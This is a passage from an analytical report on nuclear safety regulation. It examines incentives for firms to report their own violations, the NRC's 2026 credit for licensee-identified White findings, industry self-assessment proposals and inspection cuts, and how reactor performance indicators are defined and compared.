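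The same numbers show how much reporting a violation costs a firm. If a firm in the lenient group reports one and is certain to be moved to the strict group, its future costs are 0.9 × 29.69 = 26.72. If it says nothing, they are 14.06, because the regulator will probably miss the violation. If the regulator promises not to move firms that report, the cost of reporting falls to 12.66. This is 1.41 less than the cost of saying nothing, so the firm gains by reporting unless it then has to spend more than 1.41 on a repair it would otherwise have avoided. The exemption will therefore work best for faults that are cheap to fix.

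### When a lower penalty makes reporting pay

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell worked out the general condition in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Let *p* be the chance that the regulator catches a violator that doesn't report, and *F* the fine if caught. A violator will report if the penalty for reporting, *r*, is no more than *pF*. If the chance of being caught is 10% and the fine is 1,000, *r* can be at most 100. If the regulator only halved the fine for reporting, firms that reasoned this way would stay silent, because reporting would mean a certain loss of 500 instead of an expected loss of 100.

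If a violator has a 10% chance of being caught and fined 1,000, cutting the fine to 100 for those who report doesn't make violating more attractive, because the expected loss is 100 either way. Kaplow and Shavell pointed out that self-reporting saves the regulator the cost of catching those violators, and gives the violators a certain penalty instead of the risk of a larger one.

Reporting often has other costs, such as repairs, lawsuits or a stricter tier. If these total *K* whenever the violation becomes known, the condition becomes *r* ≤ *pF* − (1 − *p*)*K*. With *K* at 50, the firm reports only if the penalty for reporting is 55 or less. Once *K* passes about 111, the firm stays silent even if the regulator waives the penalty. Raising the chance of detection to 20% would restore the incentive, so rewards for reporting work better alongside inspection than in place of it.

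In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a violator knows that it has broken the rule, but in practice a firm may have to pay for an audit to find out. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico examined that case in *Environmental Self-Auditing* (2000). They showed that fines would ideally depend on how hard the firm had looked for violations. Regulators often can't observe that effort, so Pfaff and Sanchirico considered substitutes, such as whether the firm disclosed and corrected the violation.

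### What happened when firms could turn themselves in

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced fines for firms that report their own violations. Under its Audit Policy, a firm that finds a violation through systematic checks, discloses it promptly and corrects it can avoid the entire punitive part of the fine. If the discovery wasn't systematic, the reduction is 75%. The EPA can still recover whatever the firm saved by not complying, and the policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm. In *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), the EPA reported that about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities by October 1999.

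Those totals don't show how serious the violations were. Pfaff and Sanchirico's *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) compared disclosed violations with those the EPA had detected itself and found that the typical disclosure was relatively minor. The models predict this if serious violations cost more to correct, but minor violations may simply be more common among firms that audit themselves.

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008) used data on the policy and found that facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, which fits the role of *p* in Kaplow and Shavell's condition. Sarah Stafford's *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (2007), which used US hazardous waste records, also found that frequently inspected facilities disclosed more. Facilities that disclosed were less likely to be inspected later, and this benefit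 was larger for those with poor records. Stafford noted that a firm could therefore disclose strategically to reduce future enforcement.

It is less clear whether firms that disclose violations deserve lighter treatment. Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) found that firms which disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. But these firms had volunteered, and some may have decided to clean up before they disclosed anything. *Do Environmental Audits Improve Long-Term Compliance?* (2011), by Mary Evans, Lirong Liu and Stafford, studied manufacturers in Michigan and found that audits had no significant long-run effect on compliance with hazardous waste rules.

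Kjetil Telle's *Monitoring and Enforcement of Environmental Regulations* (2013) avoided the problem of volunteers by using random assignment in a small field experiment in Norway. On-site audits detected more violations than self-audits, which Telle took as evidence that firms reported evasively. More frequent audits had no effect on compliance in general, but firms complied substantially better after an audit. The experiment was too small to settle the matter, but its design makes it the best evidence here on whether firms report honestly.

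### The NRC's credit for White findings

The NRC adopted its own version of the bargain in 2026. Mirela Gavrilas, then its most senior staff official, had proposed it the previous June in *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process*. Gavrilas (2025) argued that licensees would look harder for faults in safety systems, and repair them sooner, if White findings they identified themselves didn't count in the Action Matrix. Before the change, the NRC typically gave such credit only for Green findings.

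NRC staff reviewed 84 findings above Green from 2015 to 2024. About 65% were discovered because something visibly went wrong, or through inspections after an event, follow-up of licensees' event reports or resident inspectors' yearly reviews. The rest came from NRC inspections of security, emergency preparedness and radiation safety. The staff estimated that licensees had identified roughly 20% of the White findings, but old inspection reports didn't always make clear who had found the problem.

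Gavrilas also noted the objection that an extra reward may be unnecessary, because licensees already have a duty to find such problems and enter them in their corrective action programs. But Kaplow and Shavell's condition suggests that a duty to report motivates a purely self-interested firm only if someone else might discover the breach. Discovery is more likely at a reactor than at most factories, because each nuclear site has at least two resident inspectors. The objection is therefore stronger for nuclear power than for an industry that inspectors visit only occasionally.

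All five commissioners approved the credit, according to the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2026) and their vote sheets. A plant can now remain in Column 1 with several open Whites that it identified itself.

Inspectors still examine each one. The NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026) tells them to challenge the licensee's account of the cause and check that the repairs will prevent recurrence. This is part of a yearly review of seven to nine issues, for which the NRC budgets 90 to 110 hours per site, or about 12 or 13 hours an issue. Gavrilas acknowledged that this was less work than the supplemental inspection it replaces.

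Licensees get credit for finding their own faults only up to the White grade. A licensee that finds a White fault stays in Column 1, while one that finds a more serious Yellow fault goes to Column 3. The credit therefore doesn't reward licensees for finding the most serious faults, and it gives them more reason than before to dispute a grade near the boundary between White and Yellow.

### What counts as identified by the licensee?

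Safford recorded an instruction to define a licensee-identified White clearly, because a plant's column now depends on that label. Under the NRC's *Issue Screening* (2026), in force since May 18, a problem counts as licensee-identified only if plant staff found it through "deliberate observation or good questioning attitude" and entered it in the corrective action program. An earlier edition of the NRC manual accepted only deliberate observation. A problem is self-revealed if it became apparent through an obvious failure or deterioration, such as an emergency shutdown or a burst pipe.

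The industry wants a wider definition. In *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, written for the Nuclear Energy Institute, Riti (2026) objected that the NRC treats alarms as self-revealing even when a plant installed them to catch trouble early. For example, workers carry dosimeters that sound an alarm when radiation reaches a level the licensee has chosen. Riti argued that the alarm is the intended result of active monitoring and that the licensee should get credit for it.

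| How the problem came to light | NRC definition since May 2026 | Nuclear Energy Institute's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer notices it while walking through the plant | Licensee-identified | Licensee-identified |
| An early-warning alarm sounds before any required limit is passed | Self-revealed | Licensee-identified |
| Equipment passes a test but shows deterioration | Licensee-identified | Licensee-identified |
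| Equipment fails when called on to work | Self-revealed | Self-revealed |

Riti has a point about alarms. If a plant gets no credit for early warnings, it has less reason to install alarms beyond those the rules require. But even when a dosimeter alarm limits the harm, it can mean that a worker has already walked into an area that better planning would have kept closed.

Other parts of the proposal would be easier to exploit. Riti would also credit problems seen during a test if the test procedure didn't require staff to record a failure. Licensees write many of these procedures, so their choice of wording could affect whether they get credit. He would also set a problem's label permanently when staff first log it. If staff logged a weak pump in January and neglected it until it broke in June, the fault would still count as licensee-identified. Riti accepts, though, that the breakdown could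 affect the fault's grade and the NRC's view of how promptly the licensee acted.

Under the existing definition, if staff log a problem but describe or evaluate it inadequately, and an inspector notices, the NRC treats it as identified by the inspector. Licensees therefore can't get the credit merely by recording a serious fault as a trivial one.

Riti reviewed 28 White findings since January 2020 and judged that 6 of them, now labelled self-revealed, might qualify under the wider definition. That is about a fifth of the findings, in addition to the fifth that NRC staff thought licensees had already identified. The two estimates cover different years, but together they suggest that about two in five White findings could stop counting.

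### Does the credit hide decline?

A White finding means that a plant had a fault that raised the risk of an accident, and that somebody found it. If the licensee found it, that reflects well on its checks, but the fault was just as dangerous while it lasted. Without credit for finding its own faults, a plant that searches thoroughly can look worse than one that doesn't, but the credit can also hide deteriorating maintenance as long as staff keep finding the resulting faults.

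White findings are scarce, so each one matters to anyone following the ratings. Davies (2026), in *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance Category*, reported that only five reactors were in Column 2 for 2025. Gavrilas listed masked decline among the drawbacks but thought it unlikely, because no plant in the past ten years had reached Column 3 by accumulating Whites. Crowell, in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045*, suggested that the same record might mean the rule on accumulated Whites was working as intended. The absence of such cases does not show whether the rule was useless or had deterred them.

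*Commissioner Marzano's comments on SECY-25-0045* pointed out that the two changes affect each other. If licensee-identified Whites no longer count, there will be fewer to add up, and three that do count would be a better sign of trouble because the licensee would have missed all of them. Marzano therefore approved the credit but thought it premature to stop adding up Whites. Crowell also opposed that second change. The other three commissioners approved both.

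Marzano's version would have kept the incentive and made the remaining signal clearer. The version the Commission adopted makes it harder for a plant to reach Column 2 and prevents Whites from moving it beyond that column. Nieh (2025), in *Commissioner Nieh's comments on SECY-25-0045*, replied that the Reactor Oversight Process was never meant to predict decline, and expressed confidence that resident inspectors would notice it. That relies on individual inspectors' judgement, which the NRC set out to make less important when it replaced its old ratings in 2000.

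### Penalties for false reports

The credit is of little use if a licensee can lie without being punished. NRC regulations require licensees to give the agency complete and accurate information, including the data behind their performance indicators. The NRC handles wilful breaches through traditional enforcement, which can include a civil penalty. Knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is also a crime. In 2006 the operator of the Davis-Besse plant agreed to pay $28 million after accepting that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC about the reactor's condition.

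In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, a penalty for lying deters silence only in proportion to the chance of discovery. It also does nothing about a firm that avoids looking for problems, since an honest report can omit what nobody at the firm knows. Regulators can partly address this by treating a lack of reports as a possible warning sign. The NRC tells inspectors that if one part of a plant's organisation reports few of its own problems, its staff's threshold for reporting may be too high.

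### Employees as a check on the firm

Employees often know about both the fault and the decision to keep quiet, so a firm that hides a problem risks one of them reporting it. Section 211 of the US Energy Reorganization Act forbids nuclear employers from punishing workers who raise safety concerns. A worker who is punished has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which can order reinstatement, back pay and compensation. The NRC can separately penalise the licensee, but it can't reinstate the worker.

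The law protecting workers who raise concerns makes it riskier for a firm to hide its failings, without requiring the regulator to inspect more. But it helps workers only after they have been punished. A worker must show that raising the concern contributed to the punishment, and the employer can still win with clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Workers who expect a long case and a damaged career may stay silent.

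For that reason, inspectors also try to find out, before anyone complains, whether staff feel free to speak. This check became weaker in 2026. Benney (2026) reported in *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting* that the NRC's team inspection of how plants find and fix problems would take place every three years instead of every two, with two fewer inspectors and a narrower focus on corrective action programs. Inspectors may examine employees' freedom to raise concerns as one of their yearly samples, but the NRC doesn't require it.

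## How much inspection can self-assessment replace?

Every US nuclear plant has its own system for finding and repairing faults, and the NRC and the industry have discussed since the 1990s how much less the agency could inspect as a result. In 2018 they were working on a plan to let a plant's own assessment replace one NRC inspection. Leading members of Congress objected, and the NRC dropped the idea. In 2026 it cut its standard inspections by more than a third without requiring new self-assessments in return.

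### What a plant does for itself

A corrective action program starts when somebody at the plant reports a problem. Staff judge how serious it is and whether the equipment would still work in an accident. They look for the cause, make the repair and, for more important problems, check later that the repair worked. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Engineering Inspections* (2017) gives examples of people failing at each step.

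At Arkansas Nuclear One, NRC inspectors found in 2004 that staff had noted recurring battery problems informally instead of entering them in the program. At Indian Point in New York, staff recorded a cooling-water pipe leaking an eighth of a gallon a minute in April 2016 and checked it daily. By September the leak had grown 64-fold, but they dismissed the increase as "insignificant". In October they found the room flooded several inches deep. At Diablo Canyon in California, loose electrical connections had cut off a transformer's cooling at one reactor. Staff wrote a work order to replace the connections but closed it without doing the work. In June 2009 the same fault forced operators to shut down the other reactor, two months after workers noticed its connections running hot.

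The program handles known problems. To find others, staff carry out periodic self-assessments, usually by studying one system or subject in depth. Isom (2018), in *Proposed Transformational Changes to Nuclear Regulatory Commission Engineering Inspections*, reported for an NRC working group that the quality of these assessments varied widely and that plants tended to plan them around the NRC's inspection schedule. If plants do this, they may assess a subject less carefully once the NRC stops inspecting it.

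Nuclear operators also review each other's plants. After the Three Mile Island accident, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose teams include staff from other operators. They evaluate each plant against standards of excellence that go beyond the legal minimum. The visiting staff know how other plants do the same job and have no stake in defending this plant's habits. But INPO can't suspend a licence, and it gives its results to the plant's owner in confidence, so the public can't read them. *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* argues that INPO's work complements NRC inspection and shouldn't replace it.

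### What the NRC checks for itself

Resident inspectors at each site watch operations daily, respond to events and do part of the baseline inspection program, while specialists from the regional offices carry out the rest of the program. The NRC has committed to keeping at least two resident inspectors at the existing large reactors, but it hasn't decided whether new designs will need any. It also has trouble filling existing posts. An NRC review found that seven resident offices fell below 90% staffed in 2025.

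Some regional specialists carry out engineering inspections to look for latent conditions, which are faults that stay hidden until an emergency puts the equipment to use. At the Columbia plant in Washington State, engineers changed how a small pump ran in 2001. The change left a backup cooling system unable to start properly, and nobody knew until operators needed it after an emergency shutdown in 2005. The NRC began these inspections after the 1985 loss of water at Davis-Besse, according to a defence of them in Nuclear Plant Journal (2019).

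NRC inspectors also check the corrective action program. They review its records during other inspections, look for trends twice a year and follow up selected problems each year. Until 2026, a team from outside the plant also examined the whole program every two years. This inspection matters most to the case for self-assessment, because the NRC can leave more routine checking to a plant if it knows the plant's own system works.

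### A trial in the 1990s

In 1994 the NRC began letting some licensees assess themselves in place of part of an inspection. A licensee proposed to examine a particular system, typically the service water system, which cools safety equipment. The NRC decided case by case, considering whether the licensee was a good performer and had enough qualified, independent staff. An inspector then observed some of the work on site and reviewed the results, and the NRC published a report. The agency expected this to take about a quarter of its usual effort.

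In 2000, NRC staff reviewed 23 of these assessments and estimated the effort at between a quarter and a half. Isom and his colleagues later examined the records and found no demonstrable safety gain, apart from a judgement that licensees took more responsibility for faults they had found themselves. The NRC left the arrangement out of the Reactor Oversight Process, which began in 2000.

NRC staff examined the question again in 2004. They counted 17 engineering and fire protection findings graded above Green over three years, 11 of which NRC inspectors had identified. In 7 of those 11, plant staff already knew about the problem but hadn't recognised how serious it was. NRC staff concluded that plants needed more aggressive self-assessment. However, self-assessment may still miss such problems, because people who have underrated a fault once may do so again when they assess their own work.

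### The industry's proposal of 2017

Isom's working group began looking for savings in engineering inspections in 2017, and soon outlined ways to keep the same coverage with 8 to 15% less effort. On October 11, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) proposed a larger change, in which licensees would assess themselves using standard checklists and templates instead of undergoing full NRC inspections. Each assessment team would include an expert on the subject and one staff member independent of the organisation, and would send the NRC its plan beforehand. The NEI said that licensees would spend less on supporting inspections and learn more from doing the assessments themselves.

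Two weeks later, David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that the people assessing a plant would also choose what to examine. An ideal expert would pick the equipment most likely to be faulty. But another might leave out a fault already on his to-do list, to avoid extra paperwork, or one inherited from a predecessor, to avoid blame. Lochbaum granted that NRC inspectors have biases too, but he thought these did less harm because they came from experience across the industry, whereas a plant's own expert knows where its problems are hidden.

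Lochbaum tested how well the industry judges itself by looking at a rule that lets licensees change their plants without NRC approval if the change stays within limits the agency has already accepted. Between 2001 and 2012, the NRC recorded 138 findings under this rule, and licensees submitted 10 event reports that mentioned it. By 2017, the totals were more than 150 NRC findings and 17 licensee reports, and NRC inspectors had prompted many of the 17. For example, staff at the Hatch plant in Georgia had long propped open a control room door that had to be shut to keep out radioactive air in an accident. They reported the practice in February 2007, after inspectors had questioned it the previous December.

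The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Licensees send event reports only for certain kinds of problem, so the count may omit faults they found and fixed through their corrective action programs. Lochbaum also acknowledged that plants make thousands of these decisions a year and get few of them wrong. His explanation of the errors is harder to answer. In his account, the workers sincerely believed the arrangement was acceptable and weren't hiding anything. Asking them to look again, even with a better checklist, might not change their minds.

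He also pointed out that freedom of information law covers records held by the NRC but not those held by a private company. Even if licensees published reports as detailed as the NRC's, outsiders could no longer request the documents behind them. Residents near the plants also had concerns. The NRC's *Design Inspection Review*, a list of documents from the review, includes an objection by Pilgrim Watch and a nuclear advisory committee from Duxbury, Massachusetts.

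### The working group's answer

In May 2018, Isom reported that the group had considered replacing engineering inspections with performance indicators, but decided that none of the industry's suggestions gave direct insight into hidden design faults. The group also held that the NRC needed to carry out independent engineering inspections every year. It recommended a four-year cycle for each site, with a comprehensive inspection in one year and a smaller, focused inspection in each of the other three.

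The group thought self-assessment might eventually replace one of the three focused inspections. Only licensees that met a minimum standard of performance would qualify, and NRC inspectors would review their self-assessments. Before that, the industry had to document its method, the NRC had to write its own guidance, and both had to try the arrangement out. The group concluded that, if done properly, it could make oversight somewhat more efficient and effective with no loss of safety.

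### NEI 18-07

The NEI published its draft method, NEI 18-07, that June. Under it, an expert who normally dealt with a range of equipment would study one system in depth. The team would review the plant's records, including those from its corrective action program, and a "challenge board" with independent members would question the results. Any faults would go into the corrective action program, and the NRC would decide whether they were violations.

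NRC staff went through the draft with the industry at a public meeting, and *Summary of Nuclear Regulatory Commission Public Meeting on November 1, 2018* (Thomas, 2018) records the main points of disagreement.

| Subject | NRC staff's concern | Industry's response |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | A site's own expert might not judge his or her own area objectively | Some bias was inevitable, but outside team members and the challenge board would offset it |
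| Scope | The assessment should cover everything in the NRC inspection, and NRC staff should be able to choose half the samples | Not opposed to matching the inspection, but wanted time to consider the implications |
| Training | Assessors might not be trained to review a plant as an NRC inspector would | Conceded that training was inconsistent and that the materials didn't exist yet |
| Openness | The NRC might need to file plans and reports officially and open some meetings to the public | Willing to hold final briefings in public |
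| Poor assessments | The method needed a way back to NRC inspection | Suggested a checklist for inspectors, and said the NRC had other tools |

The draft also treated three years of records as relevant. NRC staff thought this was too short for most engineering subjects. The fault at Columbia, for example, went undetected for four years.

Industry representatives acknowledged that their method was neither an inspection nor independent, and they worried that too much NRC involvement would reduce their savings. This was a basic difficulty with the proposal, because the assessment would be more trustworthy if NRC staff chose half the samples, watched the work and reviewed the results, but the savings would shrink, as they had in the 1990s. Edwin Lyman, who had taken over from Lochbaum on the project, thought the NRC was asking the right questions.

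The industry hoped that two or more plants would volunteer for a trial, and preferred to start with low-risk subjects. But Dillon (2019), in *NRC Drops Bid To Allow More Industry Self-Inspections*, reported that the plan had outraged the chairmen of the House committees responsible for energy and for government spending. In July 2019, Democrats demanded details in a letter to the NRC and in language attached to the agency's budget bill. In August, the NRC's chairwoman wrote that the proposal was no longer moving forward.

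The dispute therefore ended without the most useful evidence, a comparison of what a plant's team and an NRC team would find when examining the same equipment. The industry had offered only a written method, and its critics had relied on the record of other kinds of checks.

### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

Congress and the president prompted the next reduction. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to identify ways to improve its inspection programs, and an executive order of May 2025 directed it to reduce unnecessary burdens. That July, the NRC told inspectors to examine the minimum number of items each procedure allowed, instead of aiming for an average number as before. In *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, King (2026), the agency's most senior staff official, then proposed merging procedures, reducing samples and using smaller teams.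 King gave these estimates of yearly hours per site, which include the 2025 cuts and a separate plan for security.

| Area | Hours before | Hours proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Indicator review, corrective action programs and event follow-up | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

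The total falls by 38%. King described the old program as only slightly smaller than the one that began in 2000, which took about 2,165 hours. Crowell called this somewhat misleading, because the hours had risen to nearly 2,400 between 2007 and 2012 before falling again.

The Commission approved most of the plan on March 25, 2026, but changed two parts. King had proposed ending the regular team inspection of corrective action programs and sending a team only if there were signs of trouble. The Commission kept a smaller team inspection every three years. King had also proposed replacing an engineering inspection cycle that averaged 280 hours a year with one 175-hour inspection a year. The Commission changed that inspection to once every three years.

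In *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, Obadina and Siwy estimate that the changes would add 35 hours of inspection a year for corrective action programs and remove about 117 for engineering. If King's other estimates hold, the total would be about 1,163 hours, 42% less than under the old program.

Under the 2026 cut, engineering inspection alone falls from 280 hours a year to about 58. In 2018, the working group had considered replacing one focused inspection with a self-assessment. That would have removed at most about 53 hours a year, based on the 210 hours such an inspection later took. The 2026 cut is about four times as large, yet licensees don't have to carry out a structured assessment, let inspectors choose samples or publish a report to qualify for it. The NRC had dropped the smaller reduction, which came with those safeguards,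 only seven years earlier.

### Why the commissioners disagreed

King used statistics to argue for dropping the team inspection. Over ten years, inspectors had made 972 findings while checking how plants identify and fix problems, more than under any other procedure. Twelve were White, and none of those came from the team inspections. Crowell replied that this misrepresented the teams' purpose, which was to judge whether the plant's whole system worked, so that it would catch problems before they became serious. Wright, in *Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, added that a team from elsewhere brings a fresh perspective, which the NRC would lose if it left the work to resident inspectors.

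Marzano (2026) similarly argues in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014* that most findings from engineering inspections are minor because inspectors try to catch equipment problems before the equipment fails. A count of serious findings will therefore undervalue the inspections that work best. But the count would also be low if there were nothing serious to find, so it can't show whether the inspections are useful.

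Chairman Ho Nieh proposed holding the engineering inspection every three years. According to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*, he reasoned that inspectors could examine engineering work during other baseline inspections when necessary. Wright agreed. In *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Weaver wanted the new inspection to focus on recent engineering work for two years before moving to the three-year schedule. Crowell and Marzano wanted to keep the inspection annual, at least until the NRC had reviewed the results.

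Crowell's objection to the timing is persuasive. The existing engineering inspections began only in 2023, and the Commission had ordered a review to follow their first four-year cycle. The Commission suspended that review when it approved the cuts, so the NRC replaced the program before finding out how well it worked.

The Commission also raised the threshold for recording a fault as a Green finding. For safety equipment, an inspector now generally needs to show an actual effect, such as a pump that couldn't have been relied on to work. A mistake that only reduced the safety margin counts as minor. The licensee still has to correct it, but it may appear only in the corrective action program, which the NRC now inspects less. King's paper records a formal objection to the new threshold, and its sign-off sheet shows that the head of the NRC's Region III office did not concur. Marzano asked for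 inspection reports to include the corrective action records for minor faults, so that later inspectors could check the repairs.

Marzano also observed that the changes together meant relying more on licensees to find and correct their own faults. He called for a review of the NRC's cooperation agreement with INPO, and the Commission told staff in its March 25 memorandum to do one after they assess the new program in December 2028.

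It is too early to judge the effect of the cuts, and doing so may be hard. In 2018, regional staff told NRC headquarters that findings had dropped the previous year because inspectors had less time, and that one week was too short for an effective inspection. If shorter inspections produce fewer findings, a fall in findings after 2026 won't show that plants have become safer.

### Security drills

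The NRC also tests plants with force-on-force exercises, in which a mock attacking force tries to get past the guards. US law requires these exercises at least every three years. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the commissioners voted in April 2026 to have licensees lead the exercises while the NRC observes.

For now, the NRC runs the exercises. Licensees may write the scenario, but the NRC chooses the targets, the directions of attack and the attackers' capabilities. This limits the sampling bias that worried Lochbaum, because a plant can't steer the attack away from its weakest point. After the current three-year cycle, licensees are to conduct the exercises themselves. Morgan Lewis reports that NRC staff must present a plan for this by June 2028. How far these exercises can replace NRC inspection will depend heavily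 on whether the NRC still chooses the targets and on who supplies the attackers.

### One good plant or the whole industry?

In the 1990s trial, the NRC reduced inspections only for licensees that performed well, and the 2018 working group wanted a similar condition. The 2026 cuts, however, apply to every site, so a plant in Column 2 of the Action Matrix gets the same smaller baseline program as one with a clean record, though it also gets a supplemental inspection.

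The NRC justified the cuts with industry-wide trends, such as fewer emergency shutdowns. In a statement printed in Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026), Nieh said the cuts reflected "the high levels of industry safety performance". But an average can improve while one plant gets worse. Suppose ten plants each have ten minor incidents a year. If nine of them halve their incidents and the tenth doubles them, the total falls from 100 to 65. That drop would seem to justify inspecting the industry less, but not the tenth plant. King acknowledged that the main trend he cited was "not a measure of the performance of any given unit".

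Reducing inspection for every plant also gives each one little reason to improve, since it gets the lighter program anyway. The new rules leave regional offices some room to treat plants differently, but only if somebody notices a problem first. The offices can choose engineering samples to suit a site, do more than the minimum where performance warrants it, and send a special team if they doubt a corrective action program.

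Rewarding individual plants would be difficult too. In 2019 the industry asked for 20% fewer baseline hours overall and at least 25% fewer for higher-performing plants, according to Power Magazine. The NEI suggested that a plant could qualify as higher-performing by having nothing above Green in the Action Matrix for 12 months. Nearly every plant would meet that threshold, given that only a handful of reactors were in Column 2 for 2025, so the reward for higher performers would become another general reduction.

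The two kinds of reduction also differ in how easily the NRC could reverse them. If a single plant had earned lighter inspection, the agency could restore the full program as soon as the plant's results slipped. To reverse the cuts of 2026, it would have to recognise a decline across the industry. In its memorandum, the Commission spoke of readjusting the program if staff observe a "significant decline in safety performance". By then, some inspectors may have other jobs, since the Commission also told staff to prepare regional inspectors for work on licensing new plants. Crowell recalled that investigators of the Three Mile Island accident had blamed the NRC for being so preoccupied with licensing new plants that it neglected those already running.

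## What makes safety data comparable across firms?

Safety data from different firms can be compared if the firms count the same events by the same rule, over the same amount of operation, and someone outside the firms checks the count. The NRC's indicator for unplanned scrams, or sudden reactor shutdowns, comes close to meeting these conditions. The NRC's Green inspection findings have often not met them, because inspectors in different regions disagreed about which faults to record. But even a perfectly comparable count may be little help in judging a single reactor if the events are rare.

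### A shared definition

Licensees calculate their indicators using NEI 99-02, the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013). The institute writes the guideline jointly with the NRC and publishes it, according to the NRC's *Performance Indicator Guidance*.

A scram rapidly stops the nuclear chain reaction using control rods or another device. It is unplanned unless it was an intentional part of a planned test or operation. Scrams triggered by an operator or an automatic system both count, but only if the reactor was critical, meaning it was sustaining a chain reaction.

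Much of the rulebook deals with borderline cases, because without such rules two plants could have the same events and report different totals. A scram doesn't count if operators are completing a planned shutdown by normal procedures and scram the reactor at 35% power or less. A shutdown ahead of a tornado that threatens the power lines doesn't count either. But a scram during risky work does count, even if everybody knew it might happen.

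### The same exposure and the same period

A reactor that runs all year has more opportunities to scram than one that spends months refuelling. The indicator therefore divides scrams by the hours the reactor was critical:

Value = (unplanned scrams while critical in the last four quarters × 7,000) ÷ critical hours in the last four quarters

The rulebook uses 7,000 hours because a reactor that is available about 80% of the time runs for roughly that long in a year. If two reactors each have three scrams, the one that was critical for 8,400 hours has a value of 2.5 (Green), and the one that was critical for 6,000 hours has a value of 3.5 (White).

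Small denominators can make this kind of rate misleadingly high, so the NRC shows no value for a reactor with fewer than 2,400 critical hours. At 2,400 hours, one scram gives a value of 2.9, which is below the White threshold, so a single scram can never turn the indicator White.

Every licensee reports for the same four quarters, and each new quarter replaces the oldest. A longer period would give steadier numbers but would keep old events in the count. In 2007 the NRC replaced an indicator that covered 12 quarters with one that covers four, to reflect current performance. When the counting rules change, licensees don't have to recalculate their old data, so a long series can mix definitions.

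Dividing the number of scrams by hours makes it comparable across plants, but the danger those scrams represent still varies. Plants differ in their equipment, and NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) acknowledges that the same indicator value can mean a very different change in risk from one plant to another.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

The scram indicator has three thresholds, which the NRC derived in two ways.

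| Grade | Indicator value | How the NRC chose the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| White | Above 3.0 | About 95% of plants had stayed in the Green band |
| Yellow | Above 6.0 | Risk models showed core damage frequency rising by 1 in 100,000 per year |
| Red | Above 25.0 | Risk models showed it rising by 1 in 10,000 per year |

For the White threshold, the Nuclear Energy Institute supplied charts of the highest value each plant had recorded. The NRC considered setting the limit at the average plus two standard deviations, but rejected this because a few very poor plants would have raised both the average and the standard deviation, making the limit more lenient. Yet it used the average plus one standard deviation for another indicator, which counts unplanned power changes. A White therefore doesn't mark the same distance from normal on both indicators.

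The threshold for emergency drills has a weaker basis. The indicator measures how often plant staff correctly classify an emergency, notify the authorities and recommend protective action. NRC staff had inspection reports from 1994 to 1997 but no direct record of successes, so they assumed that plant staff had succeeded whenever inspectors reported no problem. This gave 51 failures in about 1,410 attempts, a success rate of 96%. They took the square root of the success rate as its standard deviation, got 9.7 percentage points, and rounded the resulting limit up to 90%. The NRC concedes that this may not be mathematically rigorous. For the roughly 120 attempts that it expected a plant to make in two years, the usual formula gives a standard deviation of less than 2 points. Failures can cluster in one bad drill, which increases the real variation, but a plant at 91% may still be rated Green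 while performing well below normal.

The NRC tested its first indicators on 17 reactors that senior managers had already rated. The indicators generally separated superior reactors from poor ones but were less effective at identifying average ones. Some poorly rated plants had design problems that no valid indicator covered. The test compared the indicators with ratings that critics had called subjective, so it could show that the two agreed but not that either was right.

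### Settling disputed cases

Definitions can't anticipate every event, so a licensee and its regional office can take disagreements about what counts to a working group of NRC and industry representatives. The group's approved answers become part of the rulebook, so every plant must then count similar events the same way.

In one case in *Archived FAQs* (2007), a control rod had dropped into the core and the reactor was no longer critical when operators scrammed it. The owner, PSEG, argued that the scram shouldn't count because the definition covers only scrams from a critical state. Other disputes were about a separate indicator for scrams with complications. The group decided in 2010 that a scram at Wolf Creek was complicated, and in 2011 that one at the Robinson plant was not.

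The regulated firms help write the rulebook and decide these cases, so they could narrow the definitions. But the NRC must approve each answer, and it publishes them, so outsiders can at least see where a definition has changed.

### Outside verification

The law requires licensees to report accurately, but the NRC also designed the baseline inspection program to verify their indicators independently. Inspectors verified the indicators under a separate procedure until the Commission, in its March 25 memorandum, approved removing that procedure.

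King had proposed moving the important parts of the procedure elsewhere. Inspectors are to check emergency preparedness indicators every two years. They can check the others during routine monitoring of the plant and reviews of how it handles problems, and can concentrate on the ones that seem most relevant to its performance. King argued that inspectors had found very few violations under the old procedure since 2000, and that very few of the errors would have moved a plant to a different column. Inspectors had also said the work took more time than it was worth.

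This evidence may mean that licensees report accurately without being checked, or that they were careful because they knew an inspector would look. The risk of inaccurate reporting also differs by indicator. A scram is hard to hide from the resident inspectors, and licensees have to report many events to the NRC separately. But the index for safety systems combines the plant's own records of equipment failures and hours out of service with its own risk model. An outsider would have trouble spotting an error without going through the records.

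### Enough reactors to show what is normal

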